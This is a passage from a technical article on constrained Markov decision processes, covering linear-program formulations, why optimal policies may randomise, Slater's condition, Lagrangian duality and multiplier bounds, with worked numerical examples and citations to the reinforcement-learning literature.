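# Constrained Markov decision processes, Slater's condition and interior optimal solutions

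## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, in which the decision-maker tries to maximize one quantity while keeping others within fixed limits. An inventory manager, for instance, may want to minimize total costs while keeping shortages below a given number. Engineers and planners have used the model for telecommunication networks, hospital admissions and infrastructure maintenance. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by trial and error, it is now a common way to express safety requirements. Most theorems about learning in a CMDP assume Slater's condition, which requires that some way of acting keeps every constrained quantity strictly below its limit.

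The formulation comes from operations research. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces it to 1960, when d'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne showed how to solve decision processes without constraints by linear programming. He dates the study of constraints to chapter 7 of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book. Altman (1994), in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, extended the discounted theory to countably many states. Papers on learning usually cite his 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, for the basic results.

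### States, actions, rewards and costs

An ordinary Markov decision process has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The starting state has distribution μ, and each step earns a reward r(s, a). The constrained version adds I costs, c₁(s, a) to c_I(s, a). For example, a delivery robot might earn a reward for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost of 1 for each collision.

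A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the whole history and may choose actions at random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. A deterministic policy is a stationary policy that always chooses the same action in a given state. A mixture policy draws one of several policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end.

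Write V_r(π) for the expected total reward under π and V_c,i(π) for the expected total of the i-th cost. The problem is then

maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_c,i(π) ≤ b_i for i = 1, …, I,

where b_i is the threshold for cost i. "Total" has three usual meanings, and the costs always follow the same one as the reward:

- Finite horizon: V_r(π) = E[Σ_{h=1..H} r(s_h, a_h)], for episodes of H steps.
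- Discounted: V_r(π) = E[Σ_{t≥0} γ^t r(s_t, a_t)], with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.
- Long-run average: V_r(π) = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) E[Σ_{t=1..T} r(s_t, a_t)].

Papers use different conventions, which can mislead readers. Many, including *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022), write the constraint as a utility that must reach a minimum. Setting c = −u and flipping the sign of the threshold converts one form to the other. Others, including *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021), multiply every discounted total by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 on that scale corresponds to 10 on the scale above.

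### Occupancy measures and the linear program

As a function of the policy, V_r(π) is awkward, because changing the action in one state changes how often the process reaches all the others. A change of variables removes the difficulty. In the discounted case, the occupancy measure of π is

x(s, a) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the expected discounted number of times that the process is in state s and takes action a. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). Reward and cost are now plain weighted sums: V_r(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), and likewise for each cost.

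An arbitrary table of non-negative numbers will not do for x, since the visits have to be consistent with the transition probabilities. Visits to a state s′ come either from starting there or from arriving from somewhere else, and this gives one "flow" equation per state. The whole problem becomes a linear program, that is, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints:

maximise Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) x(s, a)

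subject to Σ_a x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ_{s,a} c_i(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ b_i for every i, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

A solution x gives the policy π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′). If state s is never visited, the denominator is zero and π(· | s) can be any distribution over actions.

The same division shows that policies don't need memory, so the search can be limited to stationary policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the argument. Applying the division to the occupancy measure of any policy, including one that uses memory, produces a stationary policy. The original policy's state visits satisfy the stationary policy's flow equations. Those equations have only one solution when γ < 1, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same reward and costs.

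For a finite horizon, the program needs a separate table x_h for each step h, with flow from one step to the next, and the policy may depend on both the step and the state. For the long-run average, x(s, a) is the fraction of time spent on each pair, so the entries add up to 1 and visits into each state balance visits out. This works when every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent class, a set of states in which the process eventually settles (the "unichain" case). Otherwise the program needs additional variables, and *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Kallenberg, 1984) shows that the optimal policy is in general randomised and changes over time.

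One of Kallenberg's examples shows the reason. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step and cannot be left. From state 1, the decision-maker chooses whether to move to state 2 or state 3. From state 3, the choice is to stay or move to state 2. The process starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 4/16, 3/16 and 9/16, and the expected fraction of time in state 2 may not exceed 1/2. Always moving from state 1 to state 2 and staying in state 3 makes this fraction 7/16. A stationary policy cannot raise it further without violating the constraint, because any positive probability of leaving state 3 at every step eventually moves the whole process into state 2 and raises the fraction to 1. The optimal policy leaves state 3 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never afterwards, which adds the missing 1/16.

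### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An unconstrained Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. A CMDP need not. Szepesvári shows this with two states, left and right. In the left state one can stay, with no reward and no cost, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state one can only stay, with reward 1 and cost −1. The threshold is b = 0, and to keep the arithmetic short γ = 0, so that only the first step counts. Suppose that the process starts on the left with probability 3/4, and let q be the probability of moving right from there. Then

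V_r = (3/4)q + 1/4 and V_c = (3/4)q − 1/4.

The constraint requires q ≤ 1/3. The reward rises with q, so the unique optimum is q = 1/3, with reward 1/2. Of the two deterministic policies, moving right is infeasible and staying put has reward 1/4. If the process instead starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best q is 2/3. No single stationary policy is optimal for every starting distribution, so the definition of a CMDP has to include μ.

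The tables x that satisfy the flow equations form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner. A cost constraint that cuts through the polytope creates new corners, which generally lie partway along an edge between two deterministic policies.

Some optimal policy still randomises only a little. A linear program with |S| flow equations and I cost constraints has an optimal corner at which at most |S| + I variables are positive, so, as Chen, Zhang and Wen note, some optimal policy uses at most |S| + I state-action pairs (or all |S||A|, if that is fewer). Each visited state needs at least one action, which leaves at most I extra actions in total. The two-state example reaches this bound, using 2 + 1 = 3 pairs. A constraint that the optimum satisfies with slack adds no extra action,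 because the slack is itself one of the positive variables.

Versions of this result hold beyond finite discounted problems. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves that M constraints require at most M additional actions even with countably many states. For long-run averages in the unichain case, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) shows that with K constraints, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states. For a single constraint, *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) gives an optimal policy that either is deterministic or chooses between two deterministic policies at every step by tossing a biased coin.

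Choosing a policy at random once, at the start, and following it throughout works as well as randomizing actions at each step. The occupancy measure of such a mixture policy is the weighted average of its members' occupancy measures, so its expected reward and costs are weighted averages of theirs. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, proved for undiscounted total costs, under mild conditions, that a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies solves a problem with J constraints. The mixture weights generally differ from the action probabilities of the equivalent stationary policy because the member policies visit the states at different rates.

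In practice, people may object to randomised policies. Szepesvári mentions websites and autonomous driving, where a random decision is hard to account for afterwards. But deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, whereas with randomisation allowed the question is an ordinary linear program. Szepesvári's hardness proof turns a directed graph with N vertices into a CMDP whose states are the vertices and whose actions are the outgoing edges, with a reward of 1 for each departure from one chosen vertex. A deterministic policy that starts at this vertex and returns every m steps has a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ^m). Two constraints require this total to equal 1/(1 − γ^N), so a feasible deterministic policy must tour all N vertices, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem.

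### What a bound on expected cost guarantees

A policy is feasible if its expected cost per episode is at most the threshold b, so single episodes can exceed b. Suppose that b = 1 and that under some policy an episode has cost 0 with probability 0.9 and cost 10 with probability 0.1. The expected cost is 1, so the policy is feasible, even though one episode in ten has a cost ten times the threshold. If costs are non-negative, Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen under a feasible policy: the probability that an episode's cost is at least k times the threshold is at most 1/k. The example attains this bound at k = 10, so the bound cannot be improved using the expected cost alone.

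The average also covers starting states. In the two-state example, episodes that start on the left have an expected cost of 1/3 under the optimal policy, which exceeds the threshold of 0, but the negative costs of episodes that start on the right offset it. Mixture policies can also hide violations in the average. If the threshold b is positive and each episode uses either a policy with expected cost 0 or one with expected cost 2b, with equal probability, the mixture is feasible even though half of all episodes follow a policy that is infeasible on its own.

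Long-run averages do not always fix this. Under Kallenberg's optimal policy, the expected fraction of time in state 2 is exactly 1/2, but from the second step on, half the runs stay in state 2 forever, breaking the limit as badly as possible, and the other half never enter it. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) identifies a related defect in such problems, where the process can settle in different sets of states. The only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the process has reached. Constraining each sample path instead of the expectation avoids that defect.

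An expectation constraint limits the cost of every episode in one case, when costs are non-negative and b = 0. A feasible policy then incurs zero cost with probability one. A designer can therefore forbid a state by giving it a cost of 1 and setting b = 0. But Slater's condition then fails, because no policy can have an expected cost below the threshold.

### Strictly feasible policies and the Slater margin

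A policy is feasible if V_c,i(π) ≤ b_i for every i. It is strictly feasible, or a Slater point, if every one of these inequalities is strict. Slater's condition is the assumption that at least one strictly feasible policy exists. The Slater margin measures how much room there is:

ξ = max_π min_i (b_i − V_c,i(π)),

which for a single constraint is simply ξ = b − min_π V_c(π). If ξ > 0, Slater's condition holds. If ξ = 0, feasible policies exist but none has room to spare. If ξ < 0, the problem has no solution.

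With several constraints, Slater's condition requires a single policy that keeps every cost strictly below its threshold. For example, suppose two costs always add up to 1 and both thresholds are 1/2. One policy may bring the first cost down to 0, and another may do the same for the second, but any policy that satisfies both constraints has both costs equal to 1/2, so ξ = 0.

The margin ξ is a property of the problem and is separate from the optimal policy's slack. In the two-state example, the lowest-cost policy never moves right and has cost −1/4, so ξ = 1/4, while the optimal policy has zero slack.

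When the transition probabilities are known, ξ is easy to compute. With one constraint, it can be found by minimising the cost, which is an ordinary unconstrained problem. With several, it can be found by adding a variable z to the linear program above, replacing the cost constraints with Σ c_i x + z ≤ b_i, and maximising z. A learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it does not know ξ either. Chen, Zhang and Wen assume that some policy has slack of at least φ/(1 − γ) in every constraint and that the learner knows φ, which gives it the lower bound ξ ≥ φ/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) matters when comparing results, since a margin that is small per step can be large over a long discounted horizon.

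### Regret and two kinds of violation

Some algorithms return one policy π̂ after learning. We judge this policy by its shortfall in reward, V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂), where π* is the best feasible policy, and by its constraint violation, max(0, V_c(π̂) − b). With several constraints, there is one violation for each.

Other analyses count what happens during learning, when the algorithm plays policies π₁, …, π_K in K successive episodes. Regret is the total reward lost, Σ_k (V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)). For the constraint there are two totals, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, call soft and hard, and which other authors call weak and strong:

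weak violation = max(0, Σ_k (V_c(π_k) − b)),

strong violation = Σ_k max(0, V_c(π_k) − b).

Four episodes are enough to separate them. Let b = 10 and V_r(π*) = 20.

| Episode | Expected cost | Cost minus b | Expected reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +4 | 24 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 15 | +5 |
| 3 | 13 | +3 | 23 | −3 |
| 4 | 7 | −3 | 16 | +4 |
| Total | | 0 | | 2 |

The weak violation is 0 and the strong violation is 4 + 3 = 7. If the pattern repeats for 4,000 episodes, the weak violation is still 0 and the strong violation is 7,000. Zhou and colleagues state that, in general, the weak violation can be zero while the strong violation grows in proportion to the number of episodes, but slow growth of the strong violation guarantees slow growth of the weak one. The last column shows that the algorithm earned more than the best feasible policy in episodes 1 and 3. It did so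 because it broke the constraint, so low regret means little unless the violation is also known.

The weak measure is still useful. A policy that picks one of the four at random, with equal chances, has expected cost 10 and expected reward 19.5. It is feasible, and its shortfall of 0.5 is the regret divided by the number of episodes. Small regret and small weak violation together therefore yield a good mixture policy, even if, as here, the algorithm never played a policy near the optimum. The weak measure is also the natural choice for a budget that only has to balance over a year, but it is wrong for collisions, because a later safe episode does not undo a crash.

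Both measures use the true expected cost of each policy, so single episodes can exceed the threshold even when strong violation is zero. The measures also depend on which policies an analysis counts, because an algorithm may explore with one policy and put forward another as its current answer. A robot can hit things while exploring even if the policy it puts forward is safe. For their first algorithm, Zhou and colleagues prove that regret and weak violation grow no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors, when they count only the policies put forward. When they count the exploratory policies instead, their best bound grows as K^(3/4). "Zero violation" can likewise refer to the policy that an algorithm returns at the end or to every policy that it plays during learning.

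## The Lagrangian, and what happens as the margin shrinks

The linear program for a CMDP requires the transition probabilities, which a learner does not know. Most learning algorithms therefore remove the constraint and instead penalize cost in the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. This gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve from experience. Slater's condition limits how large the multiplier may have to be.

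### Pricing the constraint

For a single constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(b − V_c(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the weight on expected cost in the Lagrangian L. L adds λ for each unit by which a policy's expected cost is below the threshold and subtracts λ for each unit above it. With several constraints, L contains one such term for each, with its own multiplier.

The part λb is the same for every policy. Maximising L for a fixed λ therefore means maximising the expected total of r(s, a) − λc(s, a), which is an unconstrained problem with a deterministic solution. The maximum depends on λ and defines the dual function:

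d(λ) = max_π L(π, λ).

For each policy π, the Lagrangian is a linear function of λ with intercept V_r(π) and slope b − V_c(π). The dual function is the pointwise maximum of these lines, so it is convex. It has finitely many linear pieces because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

Every value of the dual function is an upper bound on the best constrained reward. To see this, take any feasible policy π and any λ ≥ 0. The slack b − V_c(π) is not negative, so

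V_r(π) ≤ V_r(π) + λ(b − V_c(π)) = L(π, λ) ≤ d(λ).

This is weak duality. The dual problem is to minimise d(λ) over λ ≥ 0, which gives the lowest of these upper bounds. The duality gap is the difference between this lowest bound and the best reward V_r(π*), and strong duality holds when the gap is zero.

The original problem and its dual differ only in who moves first. Suppose one player picks a policy π to maximize L, and an opponent then picks λ to minimize it. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves V_r(π). If it is infeasible, the opponent can drive L to −∞ by raising λ without bound. The first player should therefore choose the best feasible policy, which is the original problem. In the dual problem, the opponent picks λ before the player picks a policy.

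### Why a finite problem has no duality gap

Textbooks on convex optimisation usually derive strong duality from Slater's condition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the standard theorem that if a minimisation problem has a convex objective and convex constraints, and some point satisfies every constraint strictly, then the duality gap is zero and some finite multiplier attains the dual optimum. Papers on CMDPs often do the same. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, assume Slater's condition and list strong duality among its consequences.

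Strong duality requires less in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, because the problem can be written as a linear program. If a linear program has a feasible point and a finite optimal value, its dual has the same optimal value and some dual solution attains it, even if no point is strictly feasible. In a discounted problem the total reward is bounded, so feasibility alone guarantees this.

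It remains to check that the dual of the linear program is the Lagrangian dual problem. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write this program out. With costs in place of their utilities, it is

minimise Σ_s μ(s) W(s) + λb over all W and all λ ≥ 0

subject to W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for every s and a.

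For a fixed λ, the smallest W that satisfies these inequalities is the optimal value function of the unconstrained problem with reward r − λc. Its average over starting states is the maximum of V_r(π) − λV_c(π), and adding λb gives d(λ). Minimising d(λ) over λ then solves the dual problem. Hence V_r(π*) = d(λ*) for some finite λ*, whether or not any policy satisfies the constraint with strict inequality.

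Chen and colleagues explain the same fact through mixture policies. The Lagrangian is linear in a mixture's weights and linear in λ, so by the minimax theorem the order in which the players move doesn't change the value. They write that strong duality always holds in the finite case, citing Altman's 1999 book. They still assume Slater's condition, but they use it for the multipliers rather than for strong duality.

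Proofs for infinite problems cannot rely on a finite linear program. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses Slater's condition and the fact that the best reward is concave in the thresholds. For countably many states, Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proves that the two linear programs have equal values under suitable conditions, and its approximation by finite state spaces requires no Slater-type condition. In some other settings, a duality gap can remain even when a strictly feasible policy exists.

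Strong duality also ties the optimal policy to the optimal price. Since π* is feasible,

V_r(π*) = d(λ*) ≥ L(π*, λ*) = V_r(π*) + λ*(b − V_c(π*)) ≥ V_r(π*).

The two ends are equal, so every step in between is an equality. The optimal policy π* therefore maximises L(π, λ*), and λ*(b − V_c(π*)) = 0. The second property, called complementary slackness, means that if λ* is positive, the optimal policy's cost V_c(π*) equals the limit b.

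### What a strictly feasible policy adds

Suppose that a policy π̄ has slack of at least ξ > 0. Then every optimal multiplier satisfies

λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

Ding and colleagues adapt the proof from convex optimisation. The dual function is a maximum over all policies, so it is at least as large as the Lagrangian of π̄:

V_r(π*) = d(λ*) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*(b − V_c(π̄)) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ξ.

Subtracting V_r(π̄) and dividing by ξ gives the bound on λ*. The slack of π̄ adds at least λ*ξ to its Lagrangian, so a λ* above the bound would make that Lagrangian exceed the optimal value.

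The argument also covers prices that are only nearly optimal, which is useful because an algorithm rarely finds λ* exactly. If d(λ) ≤ V_r(π*) + ε, then λ ≤ (V_r(π*) + ε − V_r(π̄))/ξ. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) uses the bound in this general form, for all λ with d(λ) below a given level.

The best reward V_r(π*) is unknown before the problem is solved, but any upper bound on it is enough. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, an episode of H steps gives λ* ≤ H/ξ, and a discounted problem gives λ* ≤ 1/((1 − γ)ξ). *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) uses H/ξ for problems that change from one episode to the next, and this requires assuming the same margin in every episode. With several constraints, the proof bounds the sum of the multipliers, and ξ is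 the smallest of π̄'s slacks. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) bounds this sum by 1/ξ, which is correct when no two policies differ in reward by more than 1. Algorithms often use such a bound to cap λ.

No such bound exists when ξ = 0. With one constraint, every policy then has expected cost of at least b, so the lines that make up the dual function are all flat or slope downwards. The dual function therefore never increases, so if λ* minimises it, every larger λ does too. In a finite feasible problem with one constraint, the set of optimal multipliers is therefore bounded exactly when Slater's condition holds.

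The same failure can occur with several constraints. In the earlier example of two costs that always add up to 1, each with threshold 1/2, adding t to both multipliers changes the Lagrangian by t(1/2 − V_c,1) + t(1/2 − V_c,2) = 0, so both multipliers can grow together without limit.

### A two-action example

Consider one state and a single decision. The safe action has reward 0 and cost b − ξ. The risky action has reward 1 and cost b + δ. If p is the probability of the risky action, then

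V_r = p and V_c = b − ξ + p(ξ + δ).

Let ξ = δ = 0.05. The constraint allows p up to 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so the best reward is 0.5. The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = 0.05λ + p(1 − 0.1λ).

The Lagrangian reaches its maximum over p at p = 0 or p = 1, so d(λ) is the larger of 0.05λ and 1 − 0.05λ. The first expression rises with λ and the second falls, so d(λ) is smallest where they cross, at λ* = 10. Its value there is 0.5, which equals the best reward. With the safe action as π̄, the bound on the multiplier is (0.5 − 0)/0.05 = 10. This equals λ*, so the bound is tight.

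Now let the safe action's cost equal b, so that ξ = 0, and keep δ = 0.05. Only p = 0 is feasible, so the best reward is 0. The dual function is max(0, 1 − 0.05λ), which is 0 when λ ≥ 20. The duality gap is still zero, but every such λ is optimal.

If the safe action costs b + 0.01, then ξ = −0.01 and no policy is feasible. The dual function d(λ) is the larger of −0.01λ and 1 − 0.05λ. For λ ≥ 25 it equals −0.01λ, which decreases without bound as λ grows. An algorithm that minimises d(λ) would therefore keep increasing λ forever.

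For positive ξ and δ, the general solution is p = ξ/(ξ + δ) and λ* = 1/(ξ + δ). The table compares λ* with the cruder bound 1/ξ, which requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| ξ | δ | Best p | Optimal λ | Crude bound 1/ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.167 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 19.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 |
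| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | every λ ≥ 20 | none |
| −0.01 | 0.05 | infeasible | none | none |

The multiplier can be large when the margin is small, but it need not be. With δ fixed at 0.05, λ* approaches 20 as ξ shrinks, while 1/ξ grows without limit. The multiplier becomes large only if δ is small too, so that a little extra cost yields a lot of reward. Bounds that contain 1/ξ can therefore be very pessimistic for a particular problem.

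A small margin also makes the dual function almost flat to the right of its minimum, where its slope is ξ. This effect can't be seen from λ* alone. With ξ = δ = 0.05, d(λ) is within 0.1 of its minimum for λ from 8 to 12. With ξ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the range is about 18 to about 120. An algorithm that can measure d(λ) only roughly may therefore let λ drift far above λ* before it detects the error.

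### The best reward as a function of the threshold

Let v(τ) be the best reward when the threshold is τ instead of b. In the example, fix the safe cost at 0.45 and the risky cost at 0.55. A threshold of b = 0.5 then gives ξ = δ = 0.05.

| Threshold τ | Best reward v(τ) | Optimal λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | infeasible | none |
| 0.45 | 0 | every λ ≥ 10 |
| 0.475 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.525 | 0.75 | 10 |
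| 0.55 | 1 | every λ from 0 to 10 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

At τ = 0.45 the optimal multipliers start at 10 and not at 20, because the risky action now exceeds the threshold by 0.1.

The function v is concave in every CMDP. If we mix the best policies for two thresholds with equal weights, the mixture's expected cost is at most the average of the two thresholds, and its reward is the average of the two best rewards. The best reward at the average threshold is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards. The same argument works for other weights.

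The optimal multiplier is the slope of v. Moving the threshold from b to τ adds λ(τ − b) to every policy's Lagrangian, and therefore to the dual function. Weak duality at the new threshold then gives

v(τ) ≤ v(b) + λ*(τ − b).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the graph of v at b and never passes below it. Economists call λ* a shadow price because it is the rate at which the best reward improves when the constraint is relaxed. At a corner of the graph, several lines touch without crossing, and the slope of each is an optimal multiplier. The graph stops at the left end, where ξ = 0, so the touching line there can be arbitrarily steep and the set of multipliers has no upper limit.

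Tercan and Ozay derive this inequality in a more general form that also allows the starting distribution to change. When they compared it numerically with two other upper bounds for changed starting distributions, it was the tightest. But it gives no lower bound, so it cannot limit how much the reward might fall under a stricter threshold.

Concavity supplies the missing limit. Suppose that the threshold falls by ε ≤ ξ. Following π̄ with probability ε/ξ and π* otherwise lowers the expected cost by at least ε, so

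v(b − ε) ≥ v(b) − ε(V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄))/ξ.

The factor multiplying ε is the bound on λ*. In the graph, it is the slope of the line from a strictly feasible policy to the optimum.

The policy with the largest margin need not give the best bound. If we add a careful action with reward 0.6 and cost 0.47 to the example with b = 0.5, the best policy mixes the careful and risky actions and has reward 0.75, and λ* = 5. With the safe action as π̄, the bound is 0.75/0.05 = 15. With the careful action as π̄, the slack is only 0.03, but the bound is 0.15/0.03 = 5, which equals λ*.

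### Why errors matter more when the margin is small

In the two-action example with ξ = δ = 0.05, setting the threshold 0.0005 too low reduces the best p from 0.5 to 0.495. With ξ = δ = 0.001, the same mistake reduces it from 0.5 to 0.25. The loss per unit of error is λ*, which is 10 in the first case and 500 in the second.

Errors in the costs act the same way. Suppose an estimate of V_c(π) is within ε of the truth for every policy. Any policy that satisfies the true constraint with threshold b − ε also satisfies the estimated one with threshold b, and any policy that satisfies the estimated constraint has a true cost of at most b + ε. The best reward in the estimated problem therefore lies between v(b − ε) and v(b + ε). Errors in the transition probabilities have the same effect because they change the estimated expected costs, and they can also distort the estimated rewards.

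Once ε exceeds ξ, the lower end of this range disappears, and the estimated problem may have no solution even though the true one does. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, found this weakness in an earlier method that treats current estimates as exact. The estimated CMDP can be infeasible for arbitrarily long periods, during which the agent cannot use its estimates to choose actions. Their own algorithm searches among all models consistent with the data up to a confidence bound, and does not require strict feasibility.

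Operations researchers studied how such errors affect optimal values and policies before the question appeared in the learning literature. Shwartz and Altman (1991) used a generic linear program to study small changes in costs and transition probabilities, partly because these changes determine how well adaptive policies perform.

### Why a fixed price does not return a feasible policy

Since π* maximises L(π, λ*), it is tempting to find λ* first and then solve the unconstrained problem with reward r − λ*c. Designers do something similar when they tune a penalty weight by hand. The two-action example shows what goes wrong. At λ = 10,

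L(p, 10) = 0.5 + p(1 − 1) = 0.5

for every p. The optimal p = 0.5 is a maximiser, but so is p = 1, which exceeds the threshold by 0.05. Other prices are no help. At λ = 9.9 the only maximiser is p = 1, and at λ = 10.1 it is p = 0, which is feasible but gives up all the reward. Trying one penalty weight after another would never single out p = 0.5.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls this mistake "the scalarization fallacy". If maximising L(π, λ*) were enough to solve a CMDP, every CMDP would have a deterministic optimal policy, as unconstrained problems do. His two-state problem from the previous section has no such policy. In that problem λ* = 1, and the Lagrangian is 1/2 for every probability q of moving right. More generally, when the optimal policy has to randomise, the maximisers of L(π, λ*) include a line segment of occupancy measures.

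Szepesvári compares the situation with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses among the three moves with equal probability, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. But unless she also chooses with equal probability, Bob can exploit her strategy, for example by switching to paper if she always plays rock. In the two-action example, the opponent who sets λ would raise it if p = 1 and lower it to zero if p = 0. At p = 0.5 the Lagrangian is 0.5 for every λ, so changing λ cannot reduce it.

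Knowing λ* exactly is still useful with one constraint. If λ* > 0, the Lagrangian at λ* has a deterministic maximiser with expected cost at most b and another with expected cost at least b. Mixing the two so that the expected cost is b gives an optimal policy. But a slight error in λ* usually leaves only one of them as a maximiser, so the method is unreliable when λ* is estimated from data.

Updating the policy and the multiplier together does not automatically remove the difficulty. Szepesvári simulated gradient updates for a problem with one state and two actions, in which the optimal policy chooses each action half the time. When he updated the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy converged, although with marked oscillations. When he reversed the speeds, the policy kept swinging between the two deterministic extremes. He remarks that nearly all CMDP papers that update the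 two at different speeds use the arrangement that failed in his simulation. The last policy from that arrangement is unreliable, but an average may still be good. Chen and colleagues return a mixture of all the policies from their run, and note that some cases fail to converge without averaging.

### Letting the price vary during execution

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proposes to keep changing the Lagrange multipliers after training. Its motivating problem has three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent has to move to R₁ or R₂, and from either it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and should spend as much of the rest as possible in R₀. Choosing each available action with probability 1/2 is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

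With prices λ₁ and λ₂ on the two requirements, the agent in effect earns 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂. If both prices are below 1, it spends half its time in R₀, the most it can, and violates at least one requirement. If the larger price exceeds 1, the agent stays in the corresponding place for ever. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same, so the prices don't determine which one to choose. A small margin doesn't cause this problem, since a policy that stays in R₁ or R₂ with probability 0.8 at each step spends 5/12 of its time in each, which is 1/12 more than required.

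The proposed remedy treats λ as part of the state. In training, the agent learns a policy π(a | s, λ) that maximises the priced reward for every λ in a range. During execution, it follows this policy for an epoch of T₀ steps and then replaces λ with

max(0, λ + η(average cost in the epoch − b)),

where η is a step size. The price rises after an epoch with too much cost and falls after one with slack, so it serves as a memory of past excesses.

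Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost then satisfies every constraint with probability one, and that the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. B bounds how far the cost of any single step can be from its threshold. The theorem requires a strictly feasible policy and epoch averages that are unbiased estimates of the policy's expected cost. It does not guarantee that the policy for any particular λ is near-optimal, so one cannot stop the updates and keep the current policy.

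Their simulation of the three places shows the switching. At R₁ the policy alternates between always leaving and always staying. Neither is feasible alone, but the time average settles at the required third. They also ran a standard primal-dual method, which adjusts the policy gradually instead of looking up a trained response to each set of multipliers. With this method, the policy changed about 8,000 rollouts after λ₁ passed 1, which allowed larger temporary violations. In a harder test, an agent moving in a square had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

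In the two-action example with ξ = δ = 0.05, the method would play the risky action while λ is below 10 and the safe action while it is above. It would play each about half the time, so the average cost would approach the threshold b, but each risky decision would have an expected cost 0.05 above b. Over 1,000 decisions, the weak violation would be close to zero and the strong violation about 25.

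A related approach stores the accumulated cost instead of a Lagrange multiplier. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two ways of using this total. A 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues sets the reward to −∞ once the total breaks the constraint, to try to satisfy the constraint in almost every run. The 2026 method adds a bounded bonus or penalty for each change in the total. These terms largely cancel when summed over time, which makes it possible to prove bounds on both regret and constraint violation.

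## Optimal policies in the interior and on the boundary

In most of the examples so far, the optimal policy's expected cost equals the threshold b. If b is large, the optimal policy's expected cost may instead be strictly below b, which places the policy in the interior of the feasible set. A learner can then make small errors in cost without violating the constraint. Authors also use the word "interior" for two other properties, which have different consequences.

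### Three properties with one name

- An interior optimum is an optimal policy π* with V_c,i(π*) < b_i for every i. Its slack m is the smallest of the differences b_i − V_c,i(π*).
- A full-support optimum is an optimal policy with π*(a | s) > 0 for every state and action. It lies in the interior of the set of all policies, whatever its cost.
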